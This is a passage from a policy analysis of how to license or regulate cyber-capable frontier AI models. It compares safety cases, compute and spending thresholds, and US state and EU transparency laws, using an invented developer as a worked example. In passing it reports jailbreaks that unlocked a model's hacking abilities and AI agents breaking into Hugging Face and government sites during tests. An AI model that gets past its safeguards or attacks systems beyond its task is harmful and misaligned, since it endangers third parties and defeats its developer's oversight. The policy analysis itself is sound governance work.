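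A licence can come with conditions. When Lutnick lifted the June controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. These terms are the closest the US has come to setting conditions on an AI licence, but the two sides negotiated them in private, so the next developer can't use them to plan.

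The licence should expire after a set period, and the developer should have to reapply sooner if it weakens the safeguards or makes the model much more capable. Limits on users should lapse once models of similar ability are widely available, because the limits would then stop few attackers.

A developer that disagrees with a refusal can appeal, first to officials who did not make the decision and then to a court. Some evidence will be classified, so a judge may have to read it in private. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept approval regulation, partly because of this kind of procedural protection.

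### A safety case for a cyber-capable model

The main document in such an application could be a safety case, which ARI defines as "a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe" for a particular deployment. Energy and aviation companies have long had to demonstrate safety this way. A safety case also states its assumptions and the remaining uncertainties. A test report can give the model's scores and leave readers to work out whether they show that a release is safe.

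The developer of a hosted model for the general public, such as Fable 5, might claim that offering the model will not noticeably increase serious cyberattacks. The developer would first have to establish several smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers know roughly what the model can do without safeguards | Exploit tests by skilled people with a strong harness and many attempts | An outsider gets far more out of the same model |
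| The safeguards stop most misuse | Long, well-paid attempts by outsiders to break them | A jailbreak that opens up a wide range of attacks |
| Staff catch misuse that gets past the safeguards | Trials in which testers pose as customers and attack, with detection times | Staff miss the testers' attacks |
| The weights stay with the developer | An outside security audit and attempted break-ins | A theft, or a route to one |
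| Whatever still gets through adds little to what attackers have | The same tasks run on models that anyone can use | The other models fail at those tasks |

Anthropic has published some material of this kind, including the results of its search for a universal jailbreak. In a statement of 12 June, which thezvi reproduces in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, the company said that attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards totaled thousands of hours and that it kept customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. These are the company's summaries of its own work, and an agency would need the full results.

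A written safety case might have made the June dispute easier to settle. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, the claim about safeguards was false and officials were right to act. If, as Anthropic said, the technique found only minor, already known flaws that other models could also find, the safety case would still hold. Independent testers could check which account was accurate. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Her reading and the security leaders' open letter favour Anthropic's account, but they don't replace a test.

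Comparing a model's risk with that of other models has a weakness: if every developer may use the latest release as its baseline, the accepted level of risk can rise a little each time without any single model appearing to cause the increase.

A developer that wants to publish the weights would have a harder case to make because it couldn't rely on safeguards or monitoring. It would have to show that the bare model adds little to what attackers already have. ARI concedes that safety cases can't address the spread of dangerous capabilities through research, which bypasses the developer.

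### Other forms of restriction

Banning a named model is the quickest option because officials don't have to agree on how to measure danger. In June, they issued an order about a day after Amazon's call. But such a ban leaves a rival's equally capable model on sale. An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set, but the objection will apply if one does.

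A capability threshold binds every developer, and developers know in advance what to expect. It takes longer to write than a restriction on a particular model, and officials have to update it as models and attacks change. Developers may also train a model to score just below the threshold.

Staged access is the form of restriction that best fits the argument about patching, because defenders get the model before the public does and can use that time to fix flaws. But whoever chooses the defenders can easily overlook a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program.

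A temporary stop gives officials time to deal with a particular problem, so it needs a clear condition for ending. The June order did not have one that outsiders could check. An official had said the models had to be held back until the government hardened its systems, but the Atlantic Council's list of terms for lifting the controls covered only Anthropic's conduct and customers. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and nobody outside the government can tell whether government systems were any safer at the end.

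Several proposals in Congress would create a legal power to stop AI models. Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge before stopping a model (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). None of the federal proposals has become law yet (Tam, *United States*).

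The premises best support a threshold that applies to all developers, combined with early access for defenders. A temporary stop would be a useful backup for dangers that turn up after approval, as the reported Fable 5 jailbreak did. Banning a named model is hard to defend as routine policy.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Hassett's comparison puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to sell the product, as supporters of restriction want. It also suggests a kind of proof that AI developers can't supply.

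In a typical large drug trial, researchers give some patients the drug and similar patients a placebo or an existing treatment, then compare the results. Patients later buy the same drug, and it acts on their bodies in the same way whatever their intentions. Researchers can therefore use the trial to estimate how often the drug will help or harm people like those who took part.

A test can show that a model wrote a working exploit with a certain harness, but not how many attacks will follow its release, because that depends on who uses the model, what tools they give it and how many targets remain unpatched. A failed test is even weaker evidence, since a better harness or a more skilled user might succeed. The older Opus 4.6 exploited the FreeBSD flaw with a person guiding it, so a reviewer who tested the model alone could have underestimated what people could do with it. The danger can also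 fall while the model stays the same, because the FreeBSD exploit doesn't work on a patched server.

Drug regulators have a milder version of this problem. Some side effects appear only after millions of people take a medicine, and Mark and Scher include safety monitoring after sale as the last stage of the FDA's process. An AI licence would have to rely much more on monitoring, which is possible for hosted models but mostly impossible for models whose weights are published.

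Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, criticises the comparison with the FDA, arguing that the agency's legitimacy depends on its inability to drop its approval rules when they inconvenience drug companies. He was writing about the draft order that Trump cancelled in May, which would have set up voluntary testing by an intelligence agency. His objection is strong against that order, but it has little force against a licence that Congress makes mandatory and a civilian agency administers.

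Nuclear power, another of Mark and Scher's examples, is a closer match for hosted models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission to build a reactor, a licence to operate it, and features to prevent accidents. The people at risk are mostly neighbours who never agreed to it, and safety depends on the operator's day-to-day running of the plant. Both points also apply to a company that runs a cyber-capable model, but a model with published weights has no single operator to inspect.

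### Could one licensing body cope?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that frontier AI poses too wide a range of risks for any single licensing body to handle. He also expects the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on the licensing body, and thinks that licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology with so many uses.

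A licence could cover cyber capability alone. Executive Order 14409 already defines covered models by that capability, and the licensing agency would need security specialists but would not have to assess chatbots' medical advice or their effect on jobs. Ball considers cyberattacks among the most serious risks and wants government experts to test for them. He and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, have also called on Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. He therefore disagrees with supporters of a narrow licence mainly about whether officials should be able to refuse a release.

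The narrower remit addresses much of his objection about scope, but it doesn't fully separate hacking from a model's other abilities. Anthropic has said that Mythos's cyber abilities did not come from specialised training, so a delay on cyber grounds would also hold up a model that people want for ordinary programming or research. The agency could require a licence only for versions without cyber safeguards, such as Mythos 5, and leave versions like Fable 5 on sale. But officials would then have to trust the safeguards, which they did not do in June.

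Ball's worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. If leading models keep improving at hacking, an agency that licenses models only for their cyber capability will end up deciding on nearly all of them. Published criteria, deadlines and appeals would limit how it could use that power. The June order came with no public criteria. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ball said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

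## The case for transparent company-wide risk plans

Eleven months before the June order, Ball proposed a different kind of rule in a paper with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should apply to the few companies that build the most powerful AI and cover all their risky activities, including work that never leads to a product.

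Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly discuss whom the law should cover and leave open how strict it should be. The versions they describe range from making companies disclose their riskiest activities to oversight resembling that of nuclear plants, so a person can accept entity-based regulation and still want licences. They themselves say only that some form of transparency requirement is prudent. They think the main purpose of regulation, at least for now, is to find out how large the risks are.

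### What a rule about one model can miss

How dangerous a model is depends partly on its harness and on how much computing the user gives it. Models like OpenAI's o1 work through a problem before answering and do better on many tasks when they have longer to think. A test with a short time limit can therefore understate what a customer will get from them. A developer can also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each on part of a task. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one big model just because each member took less computing to train.

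Rules about release also come too late for anything that goes wrong inside the company. In the summer of 2026, AI companies' experiments led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that these incidents happened during research and testing, with unreleased models. A licence required only for release would not have applied. Mark and Scher's version might have, because it also covers training, so the incidents are a stronger argument against release rules than against licensing in general. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the law can limit the whole development and deployment process in ways that outsiders can audit.

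Some risks have little to do with any model's abilities. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own model, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep a company's models secure. A company might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately, for example when a capable agent is combined with a much weaker model that has dangerous knowledge the agent lacks.

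Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which US regulators supervise largely at the company level. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. A hosted model is more like the bank's product, since the developer can weaken its safeguards or connect it to new tools at any time.

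Ball writes in *Leviathan Waking* that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, said AI had a "cyber" problem rather than a "Mythos" problem. Ball takes this to mean that other developers will soon have models similar to Mythos.

### The trouble with counting computation

A law about dangerous models has to identify them somehow. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train, and a later amendment added that the computing also had to cost at least $100 million. The bill would have made developers of these models submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

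Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Supporters mostly defended the number as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives practical reasons for counting operations: among models of the same type, training compute correlates strongly with ability, officials can measure it fairly easily, and a high threshold leaves out small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources that went into it. These arguments were strongest while developers made progress mainly by training bigger models on more text.

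In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. It had used reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks, to train both to reason at length. o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and maths, and coding ability matters a great deal for hacking.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They cite research published by Microsoft which suggests that it had about 100 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights, though they warn that the figure could be mistaken. A rough calculation supports them. A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

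operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To train a 100-billion-parameter model with 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have needed about 170 trillion tokens, around ten times the largest amounts developers had disclosed by then. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but by the paper's estimates, all training after the main stage makes up 10 to 20 percent of it, far too little to close the gap. Whether the full-size o1 reached the 10^26 threshold is disputed.

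The count also becomes harder to define as training methods change. A developer may use a large model to write training text for a small one, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that computing counts towards the small model. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so part of the training may happen twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, the operations used to serve them could count as training. A developer might even use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model well below the threshold.

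Legislators could answer each of these questions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect different states to answer them differently. Developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. Officials would then spend scarce time auditing training records without a corresponding gain in safety.

The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds and that California's current law requires an annual reassessment. Raising a threshold helps when cheaper computing pushes too many ordinary models above it. Updating does much less to address o1-mini, because a threshold low enough to include a small, strong model would also include many larger, weaker ones.

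A law could use direct measures of dangerous abilities, as Executive Order 14409 does for hacking. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan thought experts disagreed too much about which properties were dangerous and how to test for them. That objection is now weaker for hacking because exploit tests separate models quite clearly. They also worried that developers would avoid looking for an ability if finding it brought new legal duties. That worry remains, although independent testing would reduce it.

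### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which developers to cover by how much they spend. Their sample law defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or organisation that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on covered AI research and development, or plans to spend that much in the current year. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on large and varied data, where the models are meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better.

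They offer the language only as an illustration. Legislators could choose another figure, count only spending on computing, or combine several tests. The authors expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because budgets and the list of leading companies change more slowly than training methods. They estimate that five to ten American developers are at the frontier.

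Spending is also hard to define. If a company buys $1.5 billion of chips and uses half of them to serve customers, an accountant has to decide how much of the purchase was research. This will rarely matter for the leading developers, which are probably well above the threshold on any reasonable count. The sample wording also leaves a gap that matters for hacking, because a company that spent its whole budget on specialised hacking models could argue that it never aimed for a wide range of tasks.

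A developer might also try to avoid the rule by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, but this is a minor problem for the proposal. Banking regulators already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, and so few developers are near the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice.

### Two triggers applied to one company

Suppose a company called Tarnbrook spends $3 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. Its main model, Large, has 600 billion parameters and was trained on 60 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, training it took about 2.2 × 10^26 operations, roughly twice the California threshold.

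Tarnbrook's other model, Small, has 60 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens of text. The main stage of its training took 7.2 × 10^24 operations. The company then used another 1.8 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning with security problems, and Small became better at hacking than the other model. Its training took 9 × 10^24 operations in total, or 9 percent of the threshold.

A rule could apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or it could require any developer spending over $1 billion to manage risks across the whole company.

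| Event | Rule for models above 10^26 operations | Rule for developers spending over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook sells access to Large | Applies | Applies |
| Tarnbrook sells access to Small | Does not apply | Applies |
| Tarnbrook runs 500 copies of Small in one harness | Does not apply, since training compute is unchanged | Applies |
| Staff use Small internally before its release | Does not apply | Applies |
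| A thief copies Small's weights | Does not apply | Applies, through the duty to protect weights |
| A start-up spends $5 million turning an open-weight model into a similar hacker | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The spending rule does better in four of the six cases, but only partly because of its trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid law that would regulate a developer's other risky activities once it trained one model above 10^26 operations. That law would cover Tarnbrook because of Large, and Tarnbrook's duties would then extend to Small. So most of the benefit in this example comes from making the duties company-wide. The spending trigger would matter more for a rich developer that built only small models.

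Coverage also does not guarantee that Tarnbrook handles Small well. If its plan requires hacking tests only for the flagship model, Tarnbrook can still release Small to customers without testing it for hacking.

The start-up in the last row is the biggest problem for a spending trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for serious risks from models behind the frontier. They suggest a separate set of company rules if only a few companies have a particular dangerous kind of model. They favour heavy spending on making critical infrastructure harder to attack if many people have one, because limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries.

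A footnote in their paper gives a better reply, which is that a second trigger could cover any developer, whatever its budget, whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities. They recommend using this trigger with caution. Cyber capability is now a reasonable candidate because testers can measure it. But somebody would have to test the start-up's model first, and the start-up might publish the weights before any official had heard of it. The objection therefore still applies, and it becomes more serious as the capability lag gets shorter.

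### What the cyber section of a plan should contain

A good plan lets an outsider check later whether the company followed it. An outsider can't check a promise to "take appropriate precautions", because almost any conduct would fit it. Tarnbrook should write commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that", starting with the abilities that change what it must do. The figures below are invented.

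The first threshold might be turning a known flaw into a working exploit. The second might be finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in widely used software without human help, and the third might be completing a simulated attack on a whole company network. For each threshold, Tarnbrook should state the score that counts as crossing it, such as 5 successes in 100 attempts, and what happens if the result is unclear. By default, it should treat an unclear result as a crossing until further tests give a clear one.

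The plan should describe the tests in enough detail for readers to interpret a low score, including the harness, the number of attempts, how long the model can think and the skill of the people guiding it. Tarnbrook should test with safeguards both on and off. It should also test during training and before staff start using a model, because waiting until just before release would miss the kind of accident that happened in the summer of 2026. It should test again when the harness improves or the computing budget grows substantially, even if the weights have not changed.

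Each threshold then needs its own safeguards. At the first, Tarnbrook might monitor accounts and block obvious attacks. At the second, it could refuse to write exploits for the general public, and at the third it could keep the model off the open internet, including during its own tests. The plan should also state which organisations can use any version with fewer safeguards, how Tarnbrook checks them, and when it withdraws access. The same rules should cover employees and contractors.

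Tarnbrook should protect each model's weights according to what the model can do, so Small needs at least as much protection as Large. The plan should list the attackers that the defences should stop, from a careless employee to a foreign intelligence service. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He expects a law requiring better protection to attract votes from both parties.

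For incidents, the company has to say what it will report, to whom and how quickly. The definition of an incident matters. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI did not notify the EU's AI Office of a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code, perhaps partly because the scope of the legal duty was unclear. Tarnbrook could avoid some of this doubt by counting any unauthorised access to someone else's computers as an incident, even if it happened during a test and caused no known damage.

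Finally, the plan should name the person who can halt a release and anyone who can overrule them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention one possible requirement, a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. At Tarnbrook this officer should also be able to stop a training run or a test.

Parts of the plan should stay confidential. A full description of the defences around the weights would help a thief, and publishing the exact test problems would let developers train models on them. Tarnbrook can publish its thresholds, commitments and results and give the rest to the government.

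Suppose Small crosses the second threshold a week before launch, and Tarnbrook responds by raising the threshold. A published plan is much less useful if the company can do this whenever the plan becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives a reason to allow revisions anyway. Mature risk management for AI could take decades of research, so he wants companies to release early plans while they are still rough and keep improving them, as they would the first version of a product. He suggests that critics ask how often a company revises its plan and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them.

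That is a good defence of revising a plan, but a company that weakens its plan every few months would also score well on frequency. The law could require a company to publish the old text beside the new one with its reasons, and to apply weaker terms only to models that it has not started testing. Tarnbrook could then not move the threshold for Small. It could still lower its standards gradually over several generations of models, so the objection still applies in a milder form.

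### Licensing, nationalisation and inaction

Ball returned to the subject in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Besides the objections to licensing described earlier, Ball argued against government ownership of frontier AI companies. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of their research staff, and a secret government project might be unable to employ them. Taxpayers, many of whom already dislike privately funded data centres, would have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars or more for new ones.

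Another argument against state control is that a government may keep a software flaw secret and use it for spying, whereas a company that finds a flaw in its own product normally wants to fix it. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Ball wants the US government to have strong hacking abilities, but he would accept some loss of them if companies could use models like Mythos to make everyone's software safer. The same concern applies to restrictions short of nationalisation, since the NSA both judges which models are dangerous and wants to use them.

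Ball also rejects inaction. He agrees with critics of regulation that America succeeded with computers and the internet partly by leaving them alone, and he still prefers to start with light rules. But he thinks AI is different enough to need some regulation. Markets and the threat of lawsuits often do little to prevent rare catastrophes. In February, he had complained in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the public mostly relied on faith in AI companies, but he opposed imposing technical standards because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones.

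Transparency rules appeal to someone who holds both views because companies write the first standards and outsiders get the information they need to improve them. In April, Ball proposed extending California and New York's approach to the whole country, adding more government testing and having private organisations check companies' claims. His earlier draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, also sought to clarify how ordinary liability law applies to AI and, for three years, to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules.

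In June, officials acted without public criteria, which strengthened part of Ball's case against licensing. He predicted that officials would refuse every public release until they had a standard, but this proved too pessimistic when GPT-5.6 launched in July.

Ball announced in June that he was joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law based on the state transparency laws, so his new employer has an interest in the approach. He had been arguing for it since at least 2025.

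Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to favour transparency as the main approach but now thinks it is too weak. Anthropic supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that disclosure had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take. Now that Mythos has made the cyber risk clear, he wants outside testing to be compulsory and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. But he would apply the tests to models above a compute threshold, so Tarnbrook's Small would not be tested unless the threshold were very low.

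His argument points to a limit of risk plans that supporters of restriction also stress, since Tarnbrook could follow its plan and still launch Small. Even an outside evaluator might not prevent that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal, notes that the proposed evaluator cannot block a release. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a member of the group Fathom, says that transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework." It proposes that government bodies and outside experts decide how much risk is acceptable.

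The best reply is to make the plans enforceable. Under a proposal from ARI, developers would publish plans that meet binding federal standards, and the government could penalise developers that fell short. Officials could also issue emergency orders, subject to prompt court review. This differs from a licence because Tarnbrook could launch a model without getting permission first, and officials who wanted to stop it would have to issue an order and defend it in court.

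The objection therefore succeeds against disclosure alone but is much weaker against a plan backed by legal standards and an emergency power. Open-weight models are the exception, because an emergency order after publication would come too late. The law could require developers to notify the government some weeks before they publish the weights of a model that has crossed a cyber threshold, which would give officials time to use the emergency power first.

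## What transparency laws and pledges require of developers

California, New York and Illinois each require the largest AI developers to publish a risk plan and follow it. None of them gives officials an emergency power to stop a launch that the plan allows. The European Union does, and its fines are much larger. Six American companies have also made voluntary promises in an accord with the White House, which set the first dates for keeping them on 3 December 2026.

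### The template California wrote

California's transparency act, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations or has started to. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set this threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators raised the threshold and dropped the audits to satisfy opponents.

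California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a company-wide risk plan, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework". The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the plan, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and the state can fine it for breaking its own plan.

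The plan only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, so a company might satisfy the act by saying it will consult outside assessors "where appropriate", which commits it to almost nothing.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were.

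Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027.

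The act has two gaps that the other states copied. First, its penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a company with revenue of $400 million must publish transparency reports and report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't. Second, although the heavier duties depend on the size of the company, the plan only has to cover models above 10^26 operations. Tarnbrook, the invented company from the previous section, would have to publish a plan because of its model Large, but could leave out Small, which is the better hacker.

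### What New York and Illinois added

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York and California require nearly identical plans and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and California's act does not.

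New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A repeat violation can cost $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, including ones that add reporting and publication duties, so New York could fix some of the weaknesses in its law without new legislation.

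The bill bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the office no power to turn a company away because its model is dangerous, so this is registration rather than licensing. A company that doesn't file pays $1,000 a day, a small sum for one with billions in revenue.

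Illinois copied the registration rule, the 72-hour deadline and the higher fines in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as a common state model and the audit as one of Illinois's main additions.

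The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where and why it departed from the rules, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

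The auditor checks compliance with the act's rules on plans and disclosure. It does not decide whether the plan is strict enough or whether a model is safe to release, so a developer with a weak plan could pass every year. It is also unclear how well an outsider can check compliance.

In Illinois, the audits and the duty to have a plan start on 1 January 2028, and the other duties start a year earlier. During 2027, the state will therefore require large developers to summarise risk assessments made under a plan that it does not yet require, though in practice they will have one for California. California also has new laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

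### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities, as CMS points out. The three states have no equivalent power. Tarnbrook's Small took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, so it would fall just below the EU threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because of its hacking ability.

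Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model against theft. The Code of Practice gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show some other way that it complies with the Act.

Signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter write a company-wide framework and, for each model, a report explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They send both documents to the Commission's AI Office but publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Americans reading a developer's website may therefore learn more because of California's law than because of Europe's, although European officials see much more than Californian officials do.

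Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can request documents and information under Article 91, and a developer that refuses or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

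These powers are strong in law, at least for hosted models, but the Commission has to know about a model before it can act. CMS, writing before the power to fine took effect, cited reports that the EU had largely been left out of discussions about Mythos, and expected the EU to be cautious. When OpenAI did not notify the AI Office of the RubyGems incident in May 2026, the Commission could not yet fine it.

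| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate others |
| Published | Risk plan; a report with each new model | Same as California | Same, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk |
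| Regulator only | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Audit | None | None | Yearly, by an independent auditor | No yearly compliance audit; the Code calls for outside model evaluations, with exceptions |
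| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; plan and audit from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Power to stop a release | No | No | No | Yes |

A company with annual revenue of $5 billion could face a fine of up to $150 million in Europe, but a violation in California would cost it less than two hours' revenue.

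### Which harms a plan has to address

The three state laws define "catastrophic risk" in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading its developer's or user's control; or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

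Suppose different criminals use a model to break into 4,000 clinics and small companies, and each break-in costs the victim $500,000. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each incident reaches only 1/2,000 of the threshold. A developer could foresee all of this harm and still leave it out of its plan.

The laws do not define "incident", so a state could argue that one gang's attacks through one software flaw count as a single incident. That argument would be strongest for a program that spreads by itself and damages thousands of companies overnight, and very weak for 4,000 attacks by unrelated criminals.

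The phrase about human oversight may exclude even more. The definition covers a model that merely helps someone build a biological weapon, but not one that merely helps someone hack. If a skilled criminal directs the model through each stage of a $2 billion attack on a bank, the attack arguably falls outside the definition because a person is supervising the model. If the criminal types one sentence and leaves the model to work alone, the attack probably falls inside. This is a strange place to draw the line for cyber-capable models, because a skilled person with a good model may be more dangerous than the model alone.

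It's also unclear which losses count. A hospital that cancels operations for a week loses a lot of money, but a court might not consider that loss property damage.

A developer still can't leave hacking out of its plan altogether. A model that can attack a power grid unaided poses a foreseeable risk of a single enormous incident, which the plan must address. Safeguards against that risk, such as account monitoring, would probably stop some smaller attacks too, but the state definition doesn't require the developer to measure or reduce the smaller attacks.

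The EU defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's most advanced abilities, significantly affects the EU market or public safety, and can spread at scale. The definition has no dollar figure or single-incident rule. CMS notes that the Act's recitals specifically mention offensive cyber capabilities. The Code requires every signatory to assess cyber offence, which includes making attacks much easier for people who could not have carried them out before. The 4,000 break-ins fit the EU's definition of systemic risk well if enough of the victims are in Europe.

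The definitions of a reportable incident differ even more. If a thief copies the weights of a hacking model, the state laws require a report only when the theft leads to death, bodily injury, or a catastrophe as defined above. Under the Code, the developer would have five days to make a first report. A state would most want that warning before the thief uses the model.

The state laws might not have required OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company during a test. The attack seems to have injured nobody and to have cost far less than $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

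### One release under all four laws

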